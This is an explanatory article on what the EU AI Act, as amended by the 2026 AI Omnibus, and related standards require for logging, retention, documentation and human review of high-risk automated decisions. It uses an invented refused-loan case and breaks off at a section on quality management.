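# Logging, explanation and human review of automated decisions: what the EU AI Act and comparable rules require, and what a governance scoring layer can contribute

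## Which automated decisions do the rules cover, and who must comply?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that people then make. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to work out who may receive a benefit. Two European Union laws are relevant to most of these uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the handling of personal data and limits decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires companies to show that certain AI systems meet set requirements before selling them, much as EU law does for lifts and toys. The strictest requirements short of a ban are for "high-risk" systems, and they do not apply yet. In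 July 2026 the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act to postpone them until December 2027 at the earliest.

### One refused loan

In an invented example, a software company trains a credit model on the repayment records of past borrowers and sells it under its own brand to banks, including one in the EU. An applicant asks the EU bank for a €15,000 loan to repair a roof. The model calculates a score of 540 from the application and the applicant's credit history. The bank's cut-off is 600, and a loan officer who sees both numbers signs the refusal.

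People who argue about such a refusal often confuse logs, documentation, explanations and human review. A log is a record that the system generates automatically while it runs, for example that at 10:42 version 3.1 of the model received these inputs and returned 540. An engineer can use it to reconstruct what happened, though it may not show why the score was 540 and not 610. Documentation is what the vendor writes about the model in general, including its training data, tests and known weaknesses, and it contains nothing about this applicant. An explanation is the account the bank gives this applicant of how it reached the refusal and what part the score played. In human review, a person with the power to change the refusal examines it. A bank can have one of these without the others. It might keep flawless logs but employ nobody who may overturn a score, or have an officer reconsider every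 refusal but keep no record of what the officer looked at.

A governance scoring layer is software that a company places around a decision system to score each decision, or the system as a whole, on criteria such as the completeness of the record or the model's confidence. It then acts on the score, typically by sending doubtful cases to a person.

### What makes a system high-risk

The AI Act covers only AI systems. Article 3 (reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an online archive's copy of the law) defines these as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The vendor's model qualifies because it learned from repayment records how to turn an application into a score. If the bank's staff had instead written a rule by hand that refuses anyone below a fixed income, the software would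 infer nothing, and recital 12 would keep it outside the Act. The applicant would then have to rely on other law, chiefly the GDPR.

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. The first is based on product safety law. It applies if the system is itself a product covered by the laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices and lifts, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The EU's AI Omnibus narrowed this category. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, and machinery is now covered by its own sectoral rules.

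The loan case takes the other route, through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment and the management of workers; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Annex III names particular uses within each area, and the list is exhaustive, so operating in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. Credit scoring is in point 5(b), and the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, gives credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan as an example.

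The fullest interpretation of these rules so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The Commission extended the comment period from 23 June to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, and planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects national authorities to start from them, and advises any company that classifies a system differently to keep a written record of its reasons. That advice is sensible, though a court may reject some of the draft's more debatable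 interpretations.

The European Commission starts from the purpose the provider intends for the system. Authorities establish that purpose from the instructions, sales material and technical documentation taken together. In the Commission's view, a vendor gains nothing by excluding lending in its terms of service while advertising the model to lenders.

Involving a person in the decision does not change a system's classification under the AI Act. A model used to refuse loans is high-risk whether a loan officer signs each refusal or the model issues it alone. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk. The GDPR differs because its limits on solely automated decisions depend on how much a person contributed to the decision.

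### The exemptions, and why profiling cancels them

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class, even though its use appears in Annex III, where the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level or spotting duplicates.
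- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, as when a tool polishes a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as an oddity in a teacher's grading, and nobody means it to replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

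The European Commission reads all four narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a value judgement, so a tool that does this fails the procedural test. A tool that produces a recommendation on the individual case goes beyond preparation. The provider must make this assessment itself, write it down before sale and register the system in an EU database. The AI Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the assessment and overrule it. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to get round the rules.

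These exemptions don't help the vendor of a credit model, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of the conditions it meets. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, performance at work or economic situation. Credit scoring fits this definition closely. The rule is also consistent with the exemptions, which assume that a system does not affect the substance of a decision. When software evaluates a person, its evaluation is usually a large part of that substance.

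The profiling rule can cover tools that do not score applicants. The draft describes a system that compares recruitment decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies. It could be exempt as a tool for detecting decision patterns, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This counts as profiling, so the exemption does not apply. A bank's AI-based governance scoring layer would lose the exemption for the same reason if it rated the bank's loan officers.

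The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they jointly and materially influence an individual decision. This is meant to stop anyone from avoiding the rules by splitting a credit model into modules that look harmless. A scoring layer that only flags errors in finished human decisions, or links each conclusion to its evidence, resembles the draft's examples of exempt improvements. A layer that holds back some credit refusals and lets others through is much harder to separate from the credit decision, so a cautious bank would assume that the layer and the model count as one system.

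### Credit scoring and the fraud exclusion

Point 5(b) covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score. The score may be a number, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's scoring system is also high-risk when a bank or a landlord relies on the result.

The draft narrows this scope in several ways. Because the heading of point 5 refers to essential services, the Commission includes ordinary loans, mortgages and credit lines but excludes premium credit cards, margin trading and "leisure/travel loans". A model would therefore be exempt if it were built solely for holiday loans, but not if it also covered loans for roof repairs. The vendor has to prove the narrower purpose. Systems that assess only companies are also excluded, as are systems that only set prices, unless the vendor combines pricing and credit assessment in one system.

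A model that a bank uses only to calculate how much capital to hold against possible losses is not high-risk. If the bank also uses the same system to score applicants, the system is high-risk, even if its main purpose is to calculate capital.

Point 5(b) expressly excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud, but only if fraud detection is their main intended use. The draft's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity cards or altered income statements. Such a system stays outside point 5(b) even if its output later feeds into the creditworthiness assessment. The exclusion does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, but they are high-risk under this point only if their provider also intends them to assess credit. Point 5(c), on life and health insurance, has no fraud exclusion.

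The exclusion can matter a great deal to an applicant. Suppose the bank also runs a document checker that wrongly flags the applicant's payslip as altered, and the application stops there. The applicant loses the loan, but point 5(b) attaches no high-risk duties to the checker, although the GDPR still applies to it. The draft's position is also hard to reconcile with its rule on combined systems, under which the test is their joint influence on an individual decision. The final guidelines could settle whether the exclusion or the combined-systems rule prevails when a fraud flag works in practice as a refusal.

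### What the vendor owes and what the bank owes

Under Article 3, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Here the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. The Act applies to the vendor even if it is based outside the EU, because AGORA's copy of Article 2 covers any provider that places a system on the EU market.

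The provider carries the duties that depend on design. It must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life and control the quality of its data;
- write the technical documentation and the instructions for use;
- build in automatic logging and the means for people to oversee the system;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security;
- assess conformity before sale, affix the CE marking and register the system.

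The deployer's duties, mostly in Article 26, concern how the system is used. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversight, ensure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that a high-risk system is used in the decision. Under Article 27, banks that score individuals' credit must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, though most private companies are exempt.

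The line between the roles can move. Under Article 25(1), the European Commission warns, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations in three situations, and a bank could drift into any of them:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, for instance by presenting the vendor's score to customers as the bank's own. The parties may allocate the obligations differently by contract.
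- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so, for instance by refusing loans on the output of a tool that it bought to segment customers for marketing.

Substantial modification is the hardest of these to judge. Article 3 defines it as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Moving the cut-off from 600 to 620 within the vendor's instructions looks like ordinary use. Retraining the model on data from the bank's own customers might count as a substantial modification, depending on whether the vendor planned for it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the bank's safest course is to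 have the vendor state in writing which adjustments its conformity assessment covers.

When the bank becomes the provider of that specific system, the vendor no longer holds that role but must still help the bank comply. The AI Omnibus specifies that the vendor must give the bank technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The vendor is exempt only if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers also have obligations. If the vendor integrates another company's scoring layer into its credit model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

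### When the duties start

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the loan case, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The original Act set these dates at 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

In recital 40, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and guidance, and on member states that had not yet set up enforcement authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The late standards are a good reason to give providers more time. Deployers' duties were also delayed by sixteen months, but the late standards are a weaker reason for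 that, because a bank needs no technical standard to put a competent person in charge of oversight.

Systems already on the market get much more than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so the bank's duties under the Act fall away along with the vendor's. Recital 39 widens the effect by making the first sale of a type and model decisive. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy to one EU bank in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model to other banks for years without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities face a final deadline, 2 August 2030. (The draft guidelines, which predate the Omnibus,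 still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.)

How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain or replace credit models as the economy and their borrowers change. For scoring systems within a bank's capital models, the European Commission points to the definition of a material change in existing banking rules, which supervisors already know. No comparable definition exists yet for a bought-in model that plays no part in capital calculations, so its vendor has a lot to gain from describing each retraining as routine maintenance.

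### Fines

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main high-risk duties. These duties include the provider's obligations under Article 16 and the deployer's under Article 26, and the AI Omnibus added the duties to cooperate under Article 25. Anyone who gives authorities incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Member states set the penalties for other breaches, including failure to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

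For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The AI Omnibus extended that treatment to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion faces a maximum of €60 million. If its vendor is a small company with a turnover of €8 million, the vendor's maximum is €240,000, even though it designed the model and has more duties.

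## What must a high-risk system log, and for how long?

Article 12 requires the vendor to build logging into the credit model. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their whole lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). A memo that the loan officer types after the refusal therefore cannot replace a log, and the vendor cannot limit logging to a trial period. Article 12 covers only what the system is able to record. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the bank to keep the records.

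### Three purposes and few fixed contents

The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to three tasks:

- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. Under Article 79(1), a system presents a risk if it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its use. A sudden rise in refusals for applicants from one district might be an early sign.
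- Post-market monitoring under Article 72, in which the vendor goes on collecting data about how its model performs after the sale.
- Monitoring by the deployer under Article 26(5), in which the bank watches the model in use, guided by the vendor's instructions.

These records may help an applicant who contests a refusal, but Article 12 does not mention applicants. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, likewise justifies record-keeping by the need to trace systems, check their compliance and monitor them.

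Article 12 fixes minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that compares passing faces with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. (A separate rule on human oversight generally requires two people to verify each match.)

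The Act has no such list for a credit model. It prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the technical design open, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automatically finding gaps in AI Act compliance, checks logs for six "mandatory" fields: system ID, timestamp, input reference, output, operator ID and risk flags. The fields are sensible, but Article 12 lists none of them for credit scoring. A vendor that relied on such a checker could mistake good engineering practice for a legal requirement, and might also assume that a log with all six fields necessarily complies.

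### What the draft standard adds

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC are preparing a standard, prEN 18229-1, that would turn Article 12 into requirements engineers can follow. They released the draft for comment in May 2026. The finished standard will be voluntary, but once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, vendors that follow it will be presumed to conform to the requirements it covers.

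CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the text of that draft, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances over time. Its examples include changes in the system's inputs, accuracy, security status and data quality. An expected change that does not occur is also an event. If the credit model relies on a nightly update from a credit agency and the update does not arrive, the failure belongs in the log, because the model will keep scoring applicants on old data.

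For the purposes of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for a competent authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logs could pass this narrow test by showing that an unaltered version 3.1 scored an ordinary consumer loan, even if nobody could tell from them whether 540 was a fair score. The definition does not require that the bank or the applicant be able to verify anything.

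The draft then makes the amount of traceability depend on the possible harm. The provider lists hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a potential source of harm, and consults a table that sets extra requirements based on their characteristics. If the harm is irreversible, for example, CEN would require logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

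It is uncertain how a vendor would apply this to credit. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even when it is purely economic and the person affected does not notice it. Property damage counts only if it can lead to injury or to interference with rights. A discriminatory refusal would therefore qualify, but rain damage from the unrepaired roof would not qualify on its own. It is debatable whether the refusal is irreversible. The bank can reverse it by granting the loan, but an applicant who never learns of the discrimination has no reason to ask. The vendor makes the initial judgement and may prefer the answer that requires less storage.

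DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's published contents list for the same draft, shows five groups of events to log. Two concern the analysis of hazardous situations: one covers situations relevant to systems that present a risk in the sense of Article 79, and the other covers further events relevant to health, safety or fundamental rights. The other three cover signs of a substantial modification, post-market monitoring and support for the deployer's own monitoring. A retrained credit model going live would probably belong among the signs of modification. If loan officers overrode an unusual number of scores in one week, a record of that would be useful for the bank's monitoring.

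The draft would require providers to keep reassessing which events to log. This is one of its better ideas, because a vendor can easily log the errors it expected and miss the ones customers encounter.

### The international standard and the timetable

Much of the technical detail is in a second document, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. In *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), Smith explains that the international document supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act through an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. This division follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which the international and European bodies avoid developing the same standard twice. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its normative references, so a vendor would have to follow the parts the draft relies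 on in order to comply.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, sorts the events that trigger logging into three categories. The first is operation, which includes software errors and outlying inputs. The second is automated monitoring, which includes signs of bias or of model drift (a change in a model's performance as the world comes to differ from its training data). The third is human oversight, which includes a user overriding an output. Organisations choose which of these events to log according to risk, and must justify their criteria in their technical documentation.

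Neither standard was final by autumn 2026. Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an EU-funded catalogue of standards, still listed it as a final draft in September. prEN 18229-1 was a stage behind. Its public enquiry opened on 28 May and was due to close on 27 July, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. CEN gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

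That date is well behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* set a target of late 2026 and announced exceptional measures to meet it, which allow a draft that passes its enquiry to skip the usual formal vote. After publication comes citation in the Official Journal. The Act's quality-management standard was adopted in July 2026 and cited three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, the Official Journal would cite the logging standard around the end of August 2027, about three months before the rules for credit models apply. Vendors that want their logging ready by December 2027 will have to design it from drafts.

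### A log record for the refused loan

Suppose the vendor first sells its model in January 2028, so that the exemption for older systems does not apply, and the bank refuses the roof loan that March. A useful record of the refusal might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07, Central European Time | Law, by implication |
| Model version | 3.1 | Law, by implication |
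| Input reference | Application 48213, stored copy 1 | Draft standard |
| Output | Score 540 | Law, by implication |
| Threshold | 600 | Prudent |
| Reviewer | Officer L-207 | Draft standard |
| Action | Score followed, loan refused at 11:05 | Draft standard |
| Reason | Existing repayments too high for income | Prudent |

Article 12 does not name the time, model version or output as fields that a credit model must log, so a duty to log them is at most implied. Still, it is hard to see how a vendor could serve the article's three purposes without them. If the log does not identify the version, nobody can tell whether a change in the scores followed a change in the model. A bank also cannot monitor a scoring system if it has no record of the scores. Daily averages would not let an authority reconstruct how the system handled a disputed application, even if they were enough for monitoring.

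The draft standards give varying support to three more fields: a reference to the application, an entry for the officer's action, and user IDs. CEN says what a log entry "can" contain, including input features, output values and a code for the type of event, such as a user override. In standards, "can" marks a possibility, "should" a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so the first two fields are only suggestions. User IDs have somewhat firmer support. VDE's *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists them among the information that logs must capture under the international draft, "where privacy permits".

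Recording who reviewed a result can take more work than it appears to. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what AI applications do. Its developers could then follow individual model calls and diagnose errors, but the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the person who had checked a result. Identifying that person would have meant changing the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy. The study compares the logs with the minimum contents required for remote biometric identification, which do not bind a credit vendor. The bank still has a practical reason to log a staff number, because without one it cannot find out whether one officer approves every refusal without reading it.

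The threshold and the officer's reason are worth logging even though nothing clearly requires it. If the bank later moves the threshold from 600 to 620, a score of 540 alone will not show which threshold applied in March. The officer's reason is the only field that indicates what a person thought about the case, though it is also the easiest to fill with a stock phrase.

These eight fields may never appear together in one file, because the vendor's software generates the score while the bank's loan software probably stores the threshold and the officer's decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more severe version of this problem in systems with several AI agents, where the evidence is split among the agents and no single log captures the complete decision. With one model and one officer, the fix is fairly simple, since both programs just have to use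 the same application number and synchronised clocks. Article 12 does not require this of the bank's ordinary loan software, so the bank should arrange it with the vendor before the first refusal.

### The interaction-trace gap

Only three fields in the table concern the officer, and they show little about how the officer and the model worked together. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that this gap makes ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" wherever people and high-risk systems share the work. It contends that many serious failures come from confusion over roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises, which logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors do not capture.

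The paper proposes a minimum set of additional records. Some would show when authority passed between the person and the system, and who owned the final decision. Others would compare the system's declared role with its observed role. For example, the bank in the loan case might describe the score as advice while its officers follow it 99 times in 100. The log would also record oversight checkpoints, such as whether the officer opened the file before signing, and "repair episodes", in which someone notices a misunderstanding and corrects it. Finally, "grounding signals" would indicate whether the person and the system were working from the same understanding of the case.

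The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. These examples make the failure easy to recognise but don't show how common it is. The chatbot case is also less relevant to Article 12, which covers high-risk systems, because advice on air fares is not a high-risk use.

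The text of Article 12 only partly supports the paper's legal claim. Paragraph 2 requires traceability "of the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a loan officer is not part of the system. Paragraph 3 is a bigger obstacle because it requires logs to identify the people who verify results, but only for remote biometric identification. If paragraph 2 already required every high-risk system to record human oversight in detail, this requirement to identify reviewers would add very little. Legislators therefore probably considered logging the reviewer and chose to make it compulsory only for remote biometric identification.

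A better argument for the paper's position rests on intended purpose, which the AI Act defines to include the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies. Suppose the vendor's instructions state that an officer must examine every score below 600 before the bank refuses a loan. An authority could then verify that the model stayed within its intended purpose, as the draft standard's definition of traceability requires, only if a record showed that the examination took place. Such events may also be relevant to identifying a risk. If officers confirm refusals four seconds after the score appears, the safeguard that the vendor relied on has stopped working.

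This argument justifies logging actions taken through the system, such as opening a file or overriding a score. It does not justify logging conversations between colleagues or every item in the proposed schema. It also does not apply to every system, because much depends on what the provider's instructions assume about the people involved. The claim that system-level logs are insufficient is too strong as a general statement about Article 12.

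The argument for richer logs is more convincing as a claim about evidence for human oversight, which Article 14 governs, than as a reading of Article 12. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that keeping a log and providing for effective oversight are different duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a similar point about proof, arguing that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still be useless for showing that anyone could have overseen the decision. A richer record would help show this, but would not alone fulfil the oversight duty. The bank would do well to log its officers' overrides and the time they spend on each file, but an authority would struggle to fine the vendor under Article 12 just because those fields were missing.

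### Six months, or longer

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers may hold most of the logs, but if the bank runs the model in-house, the bank will hold them and the vendor may have very little to keep.

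Six months is the minimum, and a system's purpose can require logs to be kept longer. *ComplianceAtlas* tests retention by comparing a company's stated period with the six-month figure. The test would catch a vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days, but would pass one that keeps them for exactly six months when the system's purpose calls for two years. Credit systems plausibly need a longer period. Borrowers often take more than six months to fall behind on a loan, so a vendor that deletes every log after six months could not compare its model's scores with what the borrowers later did.

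Both articles contain a special rule for financial institutions, such as banks, that must meet internal governance requirements under EU financial services law. These institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation they already maintain under that law, so the log of the roof loan goes into the bank's existing records. Because the rule sets no retention period of its own, the length depends on the banking requirements for those records. The rule does not clearly remove the six-month minimum, and a cautious bank would keep the log for at least that long.

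The ordinary rule applies to the vendor because it is a software company. The vendor might delete the technical half of the record in September 2028, while the bank keeps the officer's half for years. If the applicant complained that November, the bank could show who refused the loan but might not be able to show what the model had done. A contract that gives the bank a copy of the vendor's logs would prevent this.

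### Long retention and the GDPR

The record of the refusal is personal data about the applicant and, through the staff number, about the officer. Article 5 of the GDPR allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

The duty to keep logs conflicts little with the GDPR for the first six months. A legal obligation is a valid ground for processing personal data, and the right to erasure does not cover data that the law requires an organisation to keep. Once the compulsory period ends, either after six months or on the later date that banking law sets, the bank needs another reason to keep identifiable logs. Defending itself against a legal claim could be a valid reason, but the mere possibility that the logs will be useful later could not.

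Discrimination makes it difficult to set a retention period, because a single refusal rarely reveals it and an auditor may need thousands of decisions from several years to find a pattern. The draft standard's rule for irreversible harm would extend retention until someone can identify the harm, a date nobody knows in advance. Such an open-ended period is hard to defend under the GDPR, and the AI Act does not resolve the problem, since Articles 19 and 26(6) expressly leave room for data protection law.

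A bank can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time. It might keep the full record while the applicant can still complain, then delete the application number and staff number and keep only the model version, score, threshold and action. CEN lists de-identification as a step in logging, and according to VDE's summary, the international draft reserves long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes.

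Once the identifiers are gone, the bank can no longer answer questions about an individual refusal. The remaining record may also contain too little about the people refused to audit for discrimination. If the bank instead replaces names with codes, the GDPR still applies, because the data remain personal for as long as the bank can link a code back to the applicant.

Logging a reference to the application instead of copying every input limits the number of copies of sensitive data. The reference works only while the bank keeps the application in the form the model received. If the applicant corrects an income figure and the bank overwrites the old one, an engineer who reruns version 3.1 will get a different score and may wrongly conclude that the log is inaccurate. The table's "stored copy 1" is meant to prevent this, and the bank needs to give it the same deletion date as the identifiable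 log.

### Tamper-evident storage

An outsider may not believe a log that the bank wrote and stored. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform, puts the outsider's question as "can I believe this one without believing you".

A common way to make changes to a log detectable is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes an applicant's score from 540 to 610, the hash of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a Help Net Security article by the developer of one such tool, describes how the tool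 also digitally signs every entry with a key that the logged system does not hold.

Such a chain is good evidence that nobody has altered an entry since the software wrote it, provided that anyone who might want to alter it cannot rebuild the whole chain. A bank that controls both the log and the signing key could rewrite every entry from March onwards, or delete the most recent ones, and still have a chain with no breaks. To guard against both, the bank can regularly send the latest hash to an independent party, which can later check the chain against it.

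Even a well-protected chain is no evidence that its entries were true when they were logged. If the model read the applicant's income from the wrong field, the chain preserves the wrong income. It also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, and an entry reading "officer reviewed" is the same whether the officer spent ten minutes on the file or none.

The same developer says that any implementation based on these principles "will satisfy what Article 12 is getting at". Apart from the developer's interest in the method, this claim is too strong because Article 12 does not mention signatures or hashes, and a perfectly sealed log would still fall short if it omitted events relevant to the article's three purposes. The international draft is more measured. CEN requires organisations to identify how their logs' integrity and confidentiality need to be protected, without prescribing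 a technique.

Hash chains also make deletion harder, since removing an old entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. The bank can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The hash must include a secret random value, because an attacker could otherwise try every plausible income and score until one produced the same hash. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes both the data and the random value, and the chain remains intact.

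## What must be documented, and what does following a standard prove?

A log can show what version 3.1 of the credit model did with one application, but not how the vendor designed and tested the model. An authority needs that information to judge whether the vendor should have been selling version 3.1, so the AI Act also requires documents that people write.

| Document | Writer | Main readers | How long the writer must keep it |
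|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Vendor | Authorities | Ten years |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Vendor | The bank | Ten years, within the technical documentation |
| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Vendor | The vendor's staff, authorities | Ten years |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | Vendor | The vendor's staff, authorities | Ten years, within the technical documentation |
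| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank | The bank, the market surveillance authority | No fixed period |
| Entry in the EU database (Article 49) | Vendor | Anyone | No fixed period |

Authorities see most of these documents only if they ask. Equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights can ask too. Under Article 77, as amended in July 2026, they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the document from the vendor or the bank where necessary. The Act gives the applicant no right to see the vendor's technical documentation.

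### The technical documentation

The vendor must write the technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date. It has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, and Annex IV lists what it must contain. For a credit model, most of the work would go into four subjects:

- the design, including the model's general logic, what it optimises for, and the vendor's assumptions about the people it will score;
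- the data, including where the repayment records came from and how the vendor selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the tests, including the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory effects, with reports that the responsible person has dated and signed;
- the limits, including the model's accuracy for particular groups and the unintended outcomes that the vendor can foresee.

Annex IV also requires a description of the changes that the vendor has planned in advance. The vendor would describe routine retraining here to avoid a later argument over whether it counts as a substantial modification.

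Suppose the vendor trained version 3.1 to predict whether a borrower would miss a payment within twelve months. Someone who once paid two weeks late then counts the same as someone who stopped paying. The model could predict missed payments very accurately and still be a poor guide to who will repay a loan. An authority could find this problem in the description of what the model optimises for, but could miss it even after reading many log entries.

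Annex IV sets no minimum accuracy, but Article 15 requires an appropriate level of it. Documentation that accurately records the model's much worse performance for self-employed applicants may therefore be complete while the model breaches Article 15. Good documentation makes such a breach easier to prove, which gives vendors who fear one a reason to write vaguely.

### What the vendor must tell the bank

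Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor owes this duty to the bank, so Article 13 doesn't give a refused applicant a right to transparency, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The applicant's claim to an explanation rests on other provisions.

The vendor meets part of the duty through the instructions for use, which must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. In the loan case, the officer should be able to learn from them what a score of 540 means. If the vendor tested the model only on salaried employees, the bank needs to know that before using the model to score a self-employed roofer.

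Several items come with a qualifier such as "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A vendor might argue that its model has no such ability, so it has nothing to describe. The general duty in Article 13(1) still limits that argument, because an officer who cannot interpret a score can hardly use it appropriately. The bank should settle this before it buys, since it cannot properly explain the score to the applicant if the vendor never explained it to the bank.

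The applicant may still be able to read the instructions. Article 49 requires the vendor to register a credit model in the EU database before selling it, and Annex VIII requires the entry to include the electronic instructions, except for law enforcement and migration systems. The database is public, so the applicant could look up the model's intended purpose and stated accuracy, but would find nothing about the score of 540. The bank does not have to register its own use of the model, because the only deployers with that duty are public authorities and those acting for them.

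### Quality management and monitoring after the sale

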